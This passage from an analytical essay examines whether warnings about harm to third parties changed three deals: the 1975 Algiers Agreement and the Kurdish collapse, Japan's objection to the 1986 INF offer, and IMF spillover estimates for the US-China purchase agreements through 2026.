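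These appeals resemble warnings, but they came too late to affect the terms. They also reached only the United States, though Barzani said he had written separately to the Shah. The officials who handled them soon began to discuss the harm to their own governments. Helms (1975) forwarded Barzani's letter and recommended a comforting message to avoid "unpleasant publicity". He also recommended continuing the payments to the Kurds, arguing that they would provide useful intelligence.

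Scowcroft sent back Kissinger's instructions in *Backchannel Message From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1975). Helms was to tell Barzani that the Americans admired the Kurds' courage and were praying for them. He was also to find a "tactful way" to mention to the Iranians the problem both governments would face if there was a massacre and Barzani said they had let him down. But the United States could not work at cross purposes with Iran.

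That instruction is the closest thing in the American record to a private warning to one of the two states. In the decision rule's terms, it concerned R, the penalty for exposure, more than c, the harm to the Kurds. It also came after the Shah had signed, and it does not prove that Helms carried it out.

*Telling It Like It Is*, a 1996 Christian Science Monitor column, says that Barzani's letter got no reply. The station chief also reported on 22 March that none had arrived. Scowcroft's message shows that Kissinger did authorise an oral reply, though it offered sympathy and no action. The CIA paid the Kurds for one more month to help them extricate themselves.

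By 18 March Barzani had given up. Turkey had closed its border, Iran was about to close its own, and he told his commanders that he could not go on. Korn writes that some soldiers smashed their weapons or threw them into rivers. Iraq occupied the rest of Kurdistan in early April and met little resistance.

### Counting the refugees

Estimates of the number of refugees vary widely, partly because they count different people.

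| Source | Period | Estimate | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzani | October 1974 | nearly 400,000 | Kurds who had lost their homes, besides those in Iranian care |
| Barzani | October 1974 | 100,000 | Refugees in Iranian care |
| Korn | March 1975 | 500,000 | Refugees for whom Barzani's Tehran office was responsible |
| CIA | Spring 1975 | 150,000 | Kurdish refugees in Iran |
| House Select Committee on Intelligence | By January 1976 | over 200,000 | People who had escaped to Iran |

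Most of the displacement therefore happened before the deal. If Barzani was right that Iran was already looking after 100,000 people in the autumn of 1974, about 50,000 more had arrived by the following spring by the CIA's figure, and over 100,000 by the committee's. These differences are only a rough estimate of what the agreement added, because people also fled over the winter, some went home under an Iraqi amnesty, and Barzani was asking for aid when he gave his figures.

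The House Select Committee on Intelligence found that Iran later forced more than 40,000 refugees to return to Iraq, and that the United States refused to help the refugees or admit any of them. When committee staff asked about this, a senior official replied that "covert action should not be confused with missionary work".

The United States did admit a small number of Kurds. Sue Patterson, the vice consul in charge of immigration at the embassy in Tehran, described what happened in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats. Kurds kept coming to her office, and she cabled Washington every week or two for instructions. The State Department eventually gave her 750 places, one per family, and in May and June 1976 she processed roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people. She learned that the United States had been backing the revolt only from a newspaper article that a Kurd in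 America sent her, and said she "felt like a patsy".

### How the secret came out

Nixon and Kissinger had kept the operation secret even from most of their own government, including some of the people most likely to object. The committee that normally reviewed covert actions never met to discuss it, and its members simply acknowledged a one-paragraph description. The House Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two men feared a leak would anger the Shah and also wanted to hide the operation from the State Department, which opposed such ventures.

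The CIA's arming of the Kurds stayed secret for almost eight months after the deal. On 1 November 1975 Daniel Schorr of CBS News reported that the agency had sent them tens of millions of dollars' worth of weapons, and *The Washington Post* soon put the story on its front page. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State* (1975) records that the Shah smiled when Helms mentioned the broadcast to him the next day. Baghdad's newspapers blamed Nixon and played down Iran's part, apparently because the Iraqi government did not want to disturb its improving relations with the United States or Iran.

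Congress finished its report in January 1976, and the House of Representatives voted to suppress it until the White House had censored it. Schorr already had a copy and gave it to *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly, which printed most of it in February.

The people who disclosed the affair seem to have suffered more than those who ran it. CBS suspended Schorr, who later lost his job there, and the House set aside $150,000 to investigate the leak. Pike told the House that the CIA's special counsel had threatened to destroy his career, which the counsel denied. Kissinger called the committee's work a new version of McCarthyism and remained secretary of state. The Washington Times (2006) reports that Kissinger brushed aside the Iraqi foreign minister's complaints to him about American support for the Kurds. Scowcroft later described the end of that support as "just small potatoes" (quoted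 in Caruana, 2010).

The Shah lost some trust because he had visibly dropped the Kurds, not because of a leak. The CIA reported in the spring of 1975 that Oman, which relied on Iranian troops against its own rebels, had begun to question his reliability, and that Jordan's king was deeply concerned. Some other Arab leaders were grateful. A warning that the story might come out would have been accurate but would probably have made little difference, since the loss of trust was small and most of it came from what was already public.

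### Why knowing made no difference

The Shah's prior knowledge explains why telling him again would have achieved little, but not why he was willing to make the deal. The size of his gain seems to explain that better. The CIA thought that the Iraqi army, which had committed 80 per cent of its strength to the campaign, was well placed to attack again in the spring. The Shah would then have had to send more of his own forces or watch the Kurds lose, and either would have weakened his bargaining position. Korn calls Iraq's territorial concessions paltry, and the CIA noted that Iraq had never been able to enforce its claim to the whole river. On this reading, the river mainly gave the Shah a respectable reason to leave a war that was becoming dangerous.

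The Kurds might have lost even without an agreement. The deal's cost to them is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the spring offensive if Iran had kept supporting them. Nobody can measure that difference, but it is probably smaller than their total losses.

The Kurds' lack of leverage mattered too. Their supplies came through Iran, so they could not punish the Shah by refusing to cooperate, and they could not veto a treaty between two states. Their one threat was to reveal American involvement publicly. Helms and the station chief both took it seriously, and it may have helped to secure the message of sympathy and the extra month's money, but it did not secure an Iraqi ceasefire or American asylum in 1975.

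The American preference for a stalemate is a weaker explanation. It explains why Washington gave little weight to the Kurds' own aims, and the House Select Committee on Intelligence was right to call the policy cynical. But a government that wanted the Kurds to keep Iraq busy should have disliked the Algiers deal, and Korn reports that the deal irritated Kissinger. He accepted it because he needed the Shah more than the Kurds. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of a book by the historian Roham Alvandi, similarly describes an operation that the Shah began and ended while the United States followed. Hawraman Ali blames Washington more, describing a betrayal by the Shah and then by the United States and Israel. The two accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about who made the decision.

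One case cannot separate these influences. It is evidence against the hope that governments would stop harming outsiders if someone told them about the harm. It is weaker evidence about warnings that come with a remedy, because apparently nobody offered the Shah a remedy before he signed.

The Shah may have been able to reduce the harm to the Kurds. After about a week of fighting, he persuaded Iraq to accept a ceasefire until 1 April. At Iran's urging, Iraq also extended the period in which refugees could return, first to the end of April and then by another 20 days. By then he had stopped his aid to the Kurds and given up most of his influence over Baghdad. Before signing, he could have asked for a written ceasefire, a longer evacuation period, or foreign observers for the amnesty, and then withdrawn his support in stages as Iraq complied.

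Such terms would not have given the Kurds autonomy, but they might have let more people escape. Iran would have had to accept some delay. It is uncertain whether Saddam Hussein would have agreed, since he had staked his prestige on a military victory and his army was ready to attack. Still, a mediator who proposed these terms on 5 March, when the Shah still had something to trade, would have been asking for much less than Barzani asked for on the 10th. Japan's objection to a missile deal got results a decade later, and Japan raised it while the Americans and Soviets were still negotiating.

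## Japan's objection to an American and Soviet missile deal, 1986 to 1987

In February 1986 the United States was preparing to offer the Soviet Union a deal that would remove a class of nuclear missiles from Europe but leave half of those facing Asia. Japan, which had no seat at the talks, objected in a confidential letter, and President Reagan changed the offer within two weeks. The treaty the two countries signed in December 1987 eliminated the missiles everywhere. Unlike the Algiers Agreement, this deal changed after a third party complained, although both superpowers had other reasons to change it.

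### The SS-20 and Asia

Japan was worried about the Soviet SS-20 missile. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an American government history, the Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. It had a range of 5,000 kilometres and carried three nuclear warheads that could hit separate targets. It could reach most of Asia from bases in the eastern Soviet Union, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The United States began putting comparable missiles into Europe in late 1983. The two governments negotiated over these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in Geneva.

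By January 1985 the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers. It said 243 were in Europe, which leaves about 150 in Asia, with roughly 460 warheads. A deal limited to Europe would not have reduced the number in Asia. It might even have increased it, because the launchers were mobile and the Soviet Union could have moved missiles east instead of scrapping them.

Western governments had noticed this problem early. In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating the missiles worldwide, and the United States and its allies later ruled out any agreement that shifted the threat from Europe to the Far East. At a summit in Williamsburg, Virginia, in May 1983, the leaders of the major industrial democracies declared that their security was indivisible and that they had to approach it globally. Yoshida (2022), in *ウィリアムズバーグ・サミットへの道程* ("The Road to the Williamsburg Summit"), writes that Japan reportedly asked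 for this wording, but that Japan's influence on it still needs checking.

### Reagan's letter and Nakasone's reply

In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In a first stage of five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but the Soviet Union would keep its SS-20s in Asia.

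Japan Press Weekly (2018), which summarised newly declassified Japanese files, describes a letter Reagan sent to Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, on 6 February. Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union refused to start by eliminating the missiles worldwide, so he was leaning towards proposing to eliminate those in Europe first and cut those aimed at Asia by 50 per cent.

Nakasone replied on 10 February that he was worried about Japan's confidence in American nuclear deterrence. The Reagan Library's *Japan: Prime Minister Nakasone* folder lists his three-page letter and a four-page paper on the INF negotiations. Both were still secret when an archivist catalogued the folder in 2004.

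The Japanese foreign ministry set out its fears more fully that day in instructions to its ambassador in Washington. It thought the Soviet Union might demand something in return for removing the remaining SS-20s, such as the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from the area around Japan. It feared that Washington might also trade away the nuclear cruise missiles on its ships, leaving Japan without American protection. The ministry also worried that a public debate about American weapons in the region could expose secret agreements under which the United States had brought nuclear weapons into Japan. It told the ambassador to press for zero SS-20s in Asia.

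Washington knew before the letter that SS-20s could hit Japan, but it may have thought less about how the leftover missiles would affect later bargaining. The ministry's fear about that bargaining proved reasonable. NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks* reported that by July 1987 Moscow was insisting on keeping some missiles in Asia to counter the American nuclear presence in the region.

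### Rowny in Tokyo

Reagan also sent Edward Rowny, his special adviser on arms control, to consult governments in Asia. In his report of 14 February, included in the White House's *Allied Views on a Response to Gorbachev* (1986), Rowny complained that a *New York Times* story had reached Tokyo before him and that the Japanese press had reprinted it. The story described the plan as a 100 per cent cut in Europe and only 50 per cent in Asia. Nakasone objected confidentially, but the plan was already in the newspapers, and this publicity presumably made the plan harder for him to accept.

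Rowny told the Japanese that the plan would cut launchers by about 80 per cent worldwide. He was right by the figures above, since removing the 243 launchers in Europe and half of the 153 in Asia would leave about 77 of the original 396, a cut of 81 per cent. But the 50 per cent cut in Asia was the one that mattered to people living in Tokyo.

In his report, Rowny suggested that Washington could deal with the complaints "by how we characterize that proposal". He advised Reagan to restate the commitment to worldwide elimination and to propose an 80 per cent cut as an interim step. One possible solution was to let the Soviet Union keep about 85 missiles at three places in Siberia and label them neither European nor Asian. The original plan would have left roughly as many in Asia.

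Reagan went further than this and chose to eliminate INF by the end of 1989. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the paper he chose from, which officials wrote after the consultations. It listed five options, ranging from an 80 per cent cut to complete elimination. On 22 February Reagan wrote to Nakasone again, acknowledged Japan's concerns, and said he would propose eliminating the missiles in both Europe and Asia. American negotiators presented the new offer in Geneva two days later.

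Rowny recalled in a later interview that on his return he told Reagan and the secretary of state, George Shultz, about the hard line in Tokyo, and learned that Nakasone had already cabled the president to ask for worldwide elimination of the missiles. By Rowny's account, Reagan agreed and said, "Then that's what we'll do." Shultz argued that this would jeopardise a treaty, but Reagan still issued the instructions.

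This is Rowny's own account, given years later. It fits the order that Reagan signed, but Shultz's objection is harder to confirm. Rowny was not a neutral witness, because he had opposed the reply to Gorbachev that Shultz originally favoured. He correctly remembered advising Reagan to demand reductions in Asia as well as Europe, but his written advice also included the 80 per cent interim step.

Japan still deserves a good deal of credit for the change in February. The British and Dutch prime ministers had also written to Reagan about his plans, and European officials had doubts about the INF proposal. Reagan's envoy to Europe reported that their main worry was that withdrawing American missiles could weaken the link between the United States and Europe's defence. That worry is a reason to keep some missiles in Europe for longer, but it does not explain why Reagan went from proposing to halve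 the missiles in Asia to proposing to eliminate them. China had concerns similar to Japan's, but Reagan's second letter responded to Japan specifically.

Reagan also gave up little by making the change, so g in the decision rule was small. He had preferred worldwide elimination since 1981, and Nakasone was asking him to return to his own policy. He lost only the hope of a quicker agreement, and it is unclear whether Gorbachev would have accepted even a 50 per cent cut in Asia.

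### One hundred warheads

The Soviet Union rejected the February offer. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed in principle that each side could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads, none of them in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep its 100, or 33 missiles, in Asia, and the United States would keep its own on American territory. Reagan told Gorbachev he could accept this eight months after writing to Nakasone about zero, although he still called zero his ultimate aim.

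| Date | Proposal or agreement | SS-20s in Europe | SS-20 warheads in Asia (now about 460) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | Gorbachev's first stage | None | No cut |
| 6 February 1986 | Reagan's first plan | None | About 230 |
| 24 February 1986 | American offer after Japan's objection | None by the end of 1989 | None by the end of 1989 |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik formula | None | 100 |
| December 1987 | Treaty | None | None |

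The last step began on 17 June 1987, when General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry told the American negotiator in Geneva that he would carry an informal proposal to Moscow. Under this proposal, the Soviet Union would give up all its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles if the United States agreed to destroy its own and not convert them into other weapons. The Americans responded encouragingly. On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and his negotiators confirmed it the next day.

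The treaty covered every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had three years to destroy the longer-range missiles and 18 months to destroy the others. They could not produce or test any more such missiles, and each could send inspectors to the other's territory. Missiles with 1,939 warheads had to be destroyed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. The treaty lasted until August 2019 (National Security Archive, 2019).

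### Why zero is easier to check

If a treaty allowed the Soviet Union 33 SS-20s and an American satellite photographed one in a Siberian forest, analysts would have to work out whether it was one of the 33 or an illegal 34th. The Soviet Union would also need to keep testing its missiles and making spare parts, which could conceal a larger force. If the treaty allowed none, any missile or test flight would be a violation.

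American negotiators made this argument repeatedly, including in Moscow in April 1987. A zero limit also helped them avoid a domestic problem with inspections. Under the Reykjavik formula, they had wanted to inspect any site where extra missiles might be hidden, but Soviet inspectors would then have had the same right to enter sensitive or private property in the United States. The United States dropped the demand after Gorbachev accepted zero.

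A complete ban on the SS-20 was considerably simpler to verify than a limit of 33 missiles, but it still wasn't easy. The SS-20's first stage looked much like that of the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep, so the Americans obtained the right to monitor the SS-25 factory at Votkinsk continuously.

Moscow had reason to care about this, because a treaty needed the consent of the US Senate, which had never ratified SALT II, an earlier treaty on long-range weapons. In early 1987 Reagan signed the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which accused the Soviet Union of a pattern of violating arms agreements and described effective verification as indispensable.

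Gorbachev had other motives. Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that he wanted to end an arms race that was damaging the Soviet economy, and that by early 1987 he was less afraid of Reagan's planned missile defences. In February that year his adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him to pursue a separate INF treaty, arguing that he had to sign it soon if he wanted a larger agreement on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. In May an amateur West German pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and the embarrassment let Gorbachev replace a defence minister who had opposed his concessions.

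When an interviewer asked the Soviet spokesman Gennady Gerasimov why Moscow had changed its position, he said that both sides had become wiser and that these missiles seemed a good place to start disarming (WGBH, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gennady Gerasimov, 1987*).

Gorbachev wanted a treaty quickly, and keeping 33 missiles in Asia was a poor reason to delay one. Keeping them also had a military disadvantage, because the United States claimed the right to put 100 warheads of its own in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*. In return for giving them up, Gorbachev got the American promise not to convert missiles.

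Japan's effect on the final treaty was therefore probably smaller than its effect on the American offer. The ease of verifying a total ban, Gorbachev's hurry and the trade over conversion could have produced the same result without Japan's objection. Japan may still have helped indirectly by keeping the Asian missiles on the agenda. If Washington had opened with a 50 per cent cut in 1986, Moscow might have bargained for a smaller one, and the number of missiles left at Reykjavik might have been too large for it to give up so easily.

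### Arguments that left Japan out

Japan lobbied Moscow as well as Washington. Rowny recalled that Japanese and Chinese diplomats both pressed the Soviet Union "very cleverly" to accept worldwide elimination. They stressed verification rather than their own wish to stop being targets, arguing that the American government would have trouble getting a hard-to-verify treaty ratified and that zero was easier to verify than some other number. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union could move missiles from Asia to within range of Europe, so Washington could not promise its allies that the threat was gone.

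Rowny attended a conference in Dagomys, on the Black Sea, in June 1987, where the Chinese representative made a strong case for eliminating the missiles worldwide. Chervov and a Soviet deputy foreign minister then asked Rowny how much the Americans cared about this. Rowny said they cared a lot and the Japanese were adamant. The two officials replied that they had already heard this from the Japanese directly.

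Chervov offered to take the proposal to Moscow that same month, so the lobbying may have mattered. But the Americans had been raising the same point with the Soviets for months. Rowny's chronology is also unreliable. He said ideas he discussed at Dagomys came up "later in Reykjavik", although the Reykjavik meeting had taken place eight months earlier.

The diplomats' approach still makes sense because, unlike the flood warning in the river example, a warning about ratification can work on a government that neither cares about C nor fears exposure.

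In an example with invented numbers, the treaty is worth 60 to A without the clause and 70 with it, and B's parliament has to approve the treaty. A mediator shows A that the clause will cut the chance of approval from 90 per cent to 70 per cent, perhaps because members of parliament dislike it. A can then expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 with the clause and 0.9 × 60 = 54 without it, so A should drop the clause even if w and p are both zero. If the clause cut the chance of approval only to 80 per cent, A would expect 56 with it and keep it.

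Such a warning is also easier to believe. Japan had an obvious interest in exaggerating both the danger of SS-20s in Asia and the problems of verification, so it faced the same credibility problem as mediators in crises. But Soviet officers knew how hard it was to track a mobile missile, and Soviet diplomats could ask Americans about the Senate. Yakovlev had already used American politics to persuade Gorbachev, so this kind of argument was familiar in Moscow.

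It also spared the Soviet government from admitting that it had been threatening its neighbours. Gorbachev announced his decision publicly in written answers to an Indonesian newspaper and presented it as a way to "accommodate the Asian countries and take into account their concerns". He did not mention that he was accepting an American proposal. A mediator might do well to let a state take credit for generosity, even when it gives something up for its own reasons.

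This approach protects C only while C's interests happen to coincide with those of the parties. If engineers had found a reliable way to count 33 mobile missiles, the diplomats' argument would have lost most of its force, but the missiles would have been just as dangerous to Japan. A mediator who talks only about ratification may help A and B draft a clause that passes easily and still floods C. It would be safer to use both arguments and to check that any new version of the clause reduces the harm.

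### An ally that spoke for itself

Unlike a neutral mediator, Japan was itself the third party, so it did not have to guess what the affected people wanted. It was also an American ally with leverage. An earlier State Department memo described the United States as having "a high stake" in winning more support for its foreign policy from Asia, and especially from Japan. When Nakasone wrote that Japan's confidence in American protection was at risk, he was describing a harm to Reagan as well as to Japan.

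Reagan had told Japan about the plan, so Washington could not hide it from the country it would harm. Going ahead would probably have reduced trust between the two allies. A neutral mediator who privately warns two states about harm to a third cannot point to a similar consequence, unless the warning leaks or the third state finds out some other way. Reagan's change of mind is therefore good evidence that a warning can work when whoever gives it can cause trouble for the negotiators, but we can infer little from it about how much weight he would have given a country that could not.

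Worldwide elimination protected every country within range of the SS-20, whether or not Washington had consulted it. That included countries in Southeast Asia, although Rowny's report covered only Japan, China, South Korea and Australia. Leaving about 85 missiles in Siberia would have divided these countries' interests. The new label might have satisfied a Japanese government that mainly resented unequal treatment, but missiles at all three sites could still have hit China. Because an ally speaking for itself can accept a remedy that helps no one else, a mediator would still have to ask which other countries were in range.

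## The IMF's advice on harm to other countries and the US-China purchase deals, 2019 to 2026

The IMF advises governments, partly in confidence, on the harm their policies do to other countries, but it cannot make them change a policy for those countries' sake. In 2019 its staff estimated what other exporters would lose if China settled a trade dispute by promising to buy more from the United States. The two countries signed such a deal in January 2020, but China then bought far less than it had promised, so the deal was not a real test of the estimate.

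### What staff may raise

IMF staff meet officials of each member country, normally once a year, to discuss its economy. These meetings are called Article IV consultations, after the part of the IMF's founding treaty that requires them. They used to concentrate on the member's own stability. Staff could consider a policy's effects on other countries only if the policy also threatened to destabilise the member itself, so their advice was close to ordinary reality-testing.

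The IMF's *Article IV Consultations under the New Integrated Surveillance Decision*, a factsheet for member countries, says a 2011 review found gaps in these rules, including incomplete coverage of spillovers, the effects of one country's policies on others. The IMF's Executive Board responded in July 2012 with the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which took effect in January 2013. The consultations must now cover significant spillovers, and staff can suggest policies that would be better for the rest of the world.

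A spillover counts as significant only if it could affect the whole international monetary system, for instance by undermining global financial stability. A flood in one small country would not qualify. Under the IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), the Fund "may not and will not require a member to change its policies" for the sake of the system. The Board cannot add to the obligations governments accepted when they joined. Adding obligations would require an amendment to the founding treaty, as the IMF noted when it announced the decision.

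IMF staff can suggest only alternatives that still promote the member's own stability. These are like the holding basin in the river example, which helped C a lot with little burden on A.

The treaty does forbid members to harm others in one way, by manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage. To find such a breach, the Fund has to conclude that the member deliberately kept its currency undervalued to increase its net exports, and it must give the member the benefit of any reasonable doubt about its purpose. A government can therefore admit to the policy, and even to the harm, while denying that it meant to increase net exports.

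### Who hears the advice

| Form of advice | Who hears it first | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talk with the Managing Director, who heads the IMF | The governments concerned, in confidence | The Managing Director may tell the Executive Board |
| Article IV consultation | Officials of the member country | The Board considers a staff report, which the IMF usually publishes if the government agrees |
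| Multilateral consultation | Officials of several countries | The Managing Director briefs the Board and reports to it at the end |
| Spillover report or staff paper | Everybody | The full text |

An informal talk with the Managing Director is the closest the IMF comes to a private warning. If a problem could seriously affect the monetary system and several governments need to cooperate on it, the Managing Director must raise it with them informally and confidentially, unless they are already dealing with it elsewhere. The Board may then decide to hold a multilateral consultation, which is very similar to mediation: staff bring the governments together, analyse the likely results of different combinations of policies, and propose options. There seems to be no public record of such a consultation about the US-China purchase deals. If a Managing Director spoke to either government about the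 deals in confidence, the record of that is not public either.

Unlike the warning in the river talks, even the IMF's confidential advice may well reach the third party. The Board's directors together represent every member country, so a director who represents C can read about C's losses before the public does. Under the decision, one purpose of the staff's assessments is to let other members raise a country's policies with that country.

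The IMF can also ask the affected countries what worries them, which partly answers Stulberg's point that a mediator does not know what absent parties would have said. The IMF began publishing spillover reports in 2011, according to its *Spillover Reports* page. For the 2012 edition, staff consulted officials from the five economies with the largest effects on others and from 11 more countries, including Brazil, India and Turkey. The report left views about partner countries unattributed "to facilitate candor", according to an entry in the IMF's *Policy Papers*.

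### What the evaluations found

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks in rich countries cut interest rates almost to zero and bought huge amounts of bonds. Some of the money flowed into emerging economies, where it pushed up currencies and could leave just as quickly. This gave the IMF a reason to talk to the rich countries about spillovers, the effects of their policies on other countries.

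The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2019) found that the Fund had made commendable efforts but had struggled to promote cooperation, as it had for most of its history. The governments of the major advanced economies had closely guarded their control over exchange rates and monetary policy since the 1940s.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2019) also concluded that the Fund lacked deep expertise on monetary policy, and that its country teams changed too often to build relationships and knowledge. The big central banks had many more specialists. The Fund's spillover reports did not model financial spillovers rigorously enough to be much use to policymakers, although many people valued the attempt. The warnings may therefore have done little to raise c in the decision rule, because officials had reason to trust their own estimates more than the Fund's.

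In an earlier evaluation, from 2013, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office interviewed officials about what would make the Fund a trusted adviser. They wanted an unbiased "honest broker" who offered a range of options and struck the right balance between confidentiality and transparency. The office listed a tension between the roles of trusted confidant and global watchdog among the Fund's main problems. An official who admits in a meeting that a policy will hurt neighbouring countries may later find the point in a report that those countries' directors read. If she expects this, she will probably admit less.

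The IMF has leverage over countries that borrow from it, but the United States and China do not borrow from it. The Bretton Woods Project (2012), a group that monitors the IMF, pointed out that the regular review is the Fund's main way to advise or criticise a country without a loan. The group argued that the review still lacked influence after the 2012 reform.

These findings do not show how often a warning about spillovers changes a policy, because the evaluators could not compare governments that received a warning with similar ones that did not. A government that quietly softens a policy after a consultation may also prefer to present the change as its own idea.

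### The 2019 estimates

In 2018 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods and China retaliated. By 2019 the two governments were discussing a settlement, and China seemed likely to promise to buy more American goods. Economists call this managed trade, because governments direct some of the purchases. It can hurt other exporters even if it ends a trade war. If China needs a fixed amount of soybeans and buys more from the United States, it buys fewer from Brazil.

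IMF staff published two papers on this before the deal. *Trade Wars and Trade Deals* (Caceres, Cerdeiro and Mano, July 2019) used a model of 165 countries to estimate the long-term effects of a deal that closed the trade gap between the United States and China. It found that Korea, Malaysia and Japan were among the most exposed countries.

In November, Cerutti, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Managed Trade*, estimated the immediate effects. They assumed that China would close the whole gap, which was $337 billion in 2017, by buying American goods, and that its total imports would stay the same. Every extra dollar for an American exporter was then a dollar less for somebody else. They did not know which goods a deal would cover, so they tried three methods:

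- The size-based method spread the extra purchases over the ten types of goods that China already bought most from the United States, with more going to goods in which the American share was still small. The losses fell on China's ten largest other suppliers of each type.
- The cascading method used about 5,300 narrow product categories and included small suppliers. It switched commodities to American suppliers first, because one country's soybeans are much like another's, and then manufactured goods until the gap closed.
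- The hybrid method kept the ten types of goods but used the narrow categories and about 200 economies.

Each supplier lost sales in proportion to its share of the market. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that China buys 80 shiploads of soybeans from outside the United States, 60 of them from Brazil. If China then buys 20 of the 80 from American farmers instead, Brazil loses 15.

By the size-based method, the European Union would lose $61 billion in exports to China, Japan $54 billion, Korea $46 billion and a group of Southeast Asian countries $45 billion. Brazil would lose exports worth 1.3 per cent of its GDP, mostly soybeans. The hybrid method put the loss at 12.2 per cent of GDP for Mongolia, which sells coal and copper to China, and 9.4 per cent for Turkmenistan, which sells it gas. The size-based method left out both countries because they were not among the biggest suppliers. Korea's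 estimated loss was 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of GDP, depending on the method.

These are lost sales to China, not lost income. A Brazilian farmer who loses a Chinese buyer may find another in a country that used to buy American soybeans. The estimates are also based on the assumption that one country's goods are perfect substitutes for another's, and they exclude the effect of contracts that might protect a country like Mongolia. Cerutti and colleagues thought the losses could be significant if the world market split into separate markets with different prices. That had already happened with soybeans in 2018, when Chinese tariffs pushed the price of American beans down and the price of Brazilian beans up.

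### Whether the warning changed the deal

In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. That averages $100 billion a year, or about 30 per cent of the gap in the staff's scenario. If the harm shrank in proportion and the mix of goods was the same, Brazil's loss would fall from 1.3 per cent of GDP to about 0.4.

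No public evidence suggests that the IMF's estimates made the deal smaller. The staff invented their scenario because they knew very little about the talks, so comparing it with the final deal can't show whether the negotiators cut anything. The staff advised against managed trade, but the final agreement centred on purchase commitments. However, the working drafts are not public, so the negotiators could have lowered the target for one product or dropped another without anyone outside the talks knowing.

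The IMF included a summary of the estimates in its 2019 report on China's Article IV consultation. Chinese officials almost certainly saw the summary, and the American director on the IMF's Board would have received the same report. There is no public record of what staff and officials said about the estimates in the meetings.

The estimates may also have contained little that was new to either government. The staff worked mainly from published trade statistics, so the figures were easy to check, but either government could also have easily worked them out beforehand. Cerutti and colleagues mention that economists at the bank Barclays had produced a similar list of countries at risk, which included Brazil for its soybeans. Many of the exporters at risk were in countries allied to the United States, as Japan was in the missile talks, but this did not visibly help.

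### A promise that China did not keep

Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, calculated that China bought only 57 per cent of what it had promised for 2020 and 2021. According to The Jakarta Post (2022), the target was $502.4 billion and actual purchases came to $288.8 billion. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level, without the extra $200 billion, would have come to about $302 billion, some $14 billion more than China bought. Bown attributed the shortfall partly to the pandemic and the recession, and partly to a lack of other policies that might have given the agreement a chance.

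Compared with 2017, then, the deal as a whole gave American exporters no extra Chinese business that could have come at other countries' expense. Some other countries may still have lost sales of particular products. Exporters who had gained from the trade war could also have lost some of those gains, which the estimates would miss because they used trade before the tariffs as their baseline.

The staff had estimated what would happen *if* China bought the goods, so this does not make their forecast wrong. But a minister who receives the next warning may remember only that the harm predicted last time did not occur. A mediator could guard against this by giving separate figures for the harm if the states carry out the clause and for the chance that they will.

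A's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the embankments are to be built. In the river example, the more caring version of A dropped a clause worth 10 because it counted the harm to others as 12. If A thinks there is only an even chance that anybody will build the embankments, it counts the harm as 6. If A's gain comes from the farmland that the embankments protect, the gain also halves, to 5, and A still drops the clause. But if the gain comes from announcing the treaty, A gets the full 10 either way and keeps the clause.

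Purchase promises are probably more like the latter case, since a president can celebrate one on the day he signs it. A government may therefore ignore a warning about a promise it privately expects to fall short, which makes harm to other countries more likely if the other side does keep its word.

### Soybeans in 2025 and 2026

Another tariff war in 2025 cut American farm exports to China by 65.7 per cent, to $8.4 billion, according to ARY News' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually*. The two countries agreed a truce that autumn. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese promise to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. After a summit in May 2026, China also promised to buy at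 least $17 billion a year of other American farm goods until 2028, with a smaller amount for the rest of 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*.

These were again managed trade of the kind the IMF's staff had advised against. Unlike C in the river example, Brazil could read the main terms as soon as the White House published them. What the negotiators said to each other about Brazil is not public.

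Brazil has sold China far more soybeans than the United States has in 2026. *Brazil widens lead over US in China's soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal* (Patrick, 2026) reports Chinese customs figures for the first half of the year. *US Soybean Exports Gain Ground as Wheat Sales Lag* (Good, 2026) gives American figures for the third quarter, and the Russian news agency Prime added up the value of China's imports from January to October.

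| 2026 | From the United States | From Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| January to June, arrivals in China | 9.31 million tonnes (down 42.4%) | 34.75 million tonnes (up 9.1%) |
| July to September, exports to China | 2.46 million tonnes | 21.69 million tonnes |
| January to October, value of China's imports | $5.5 billion | $34.9 billion |

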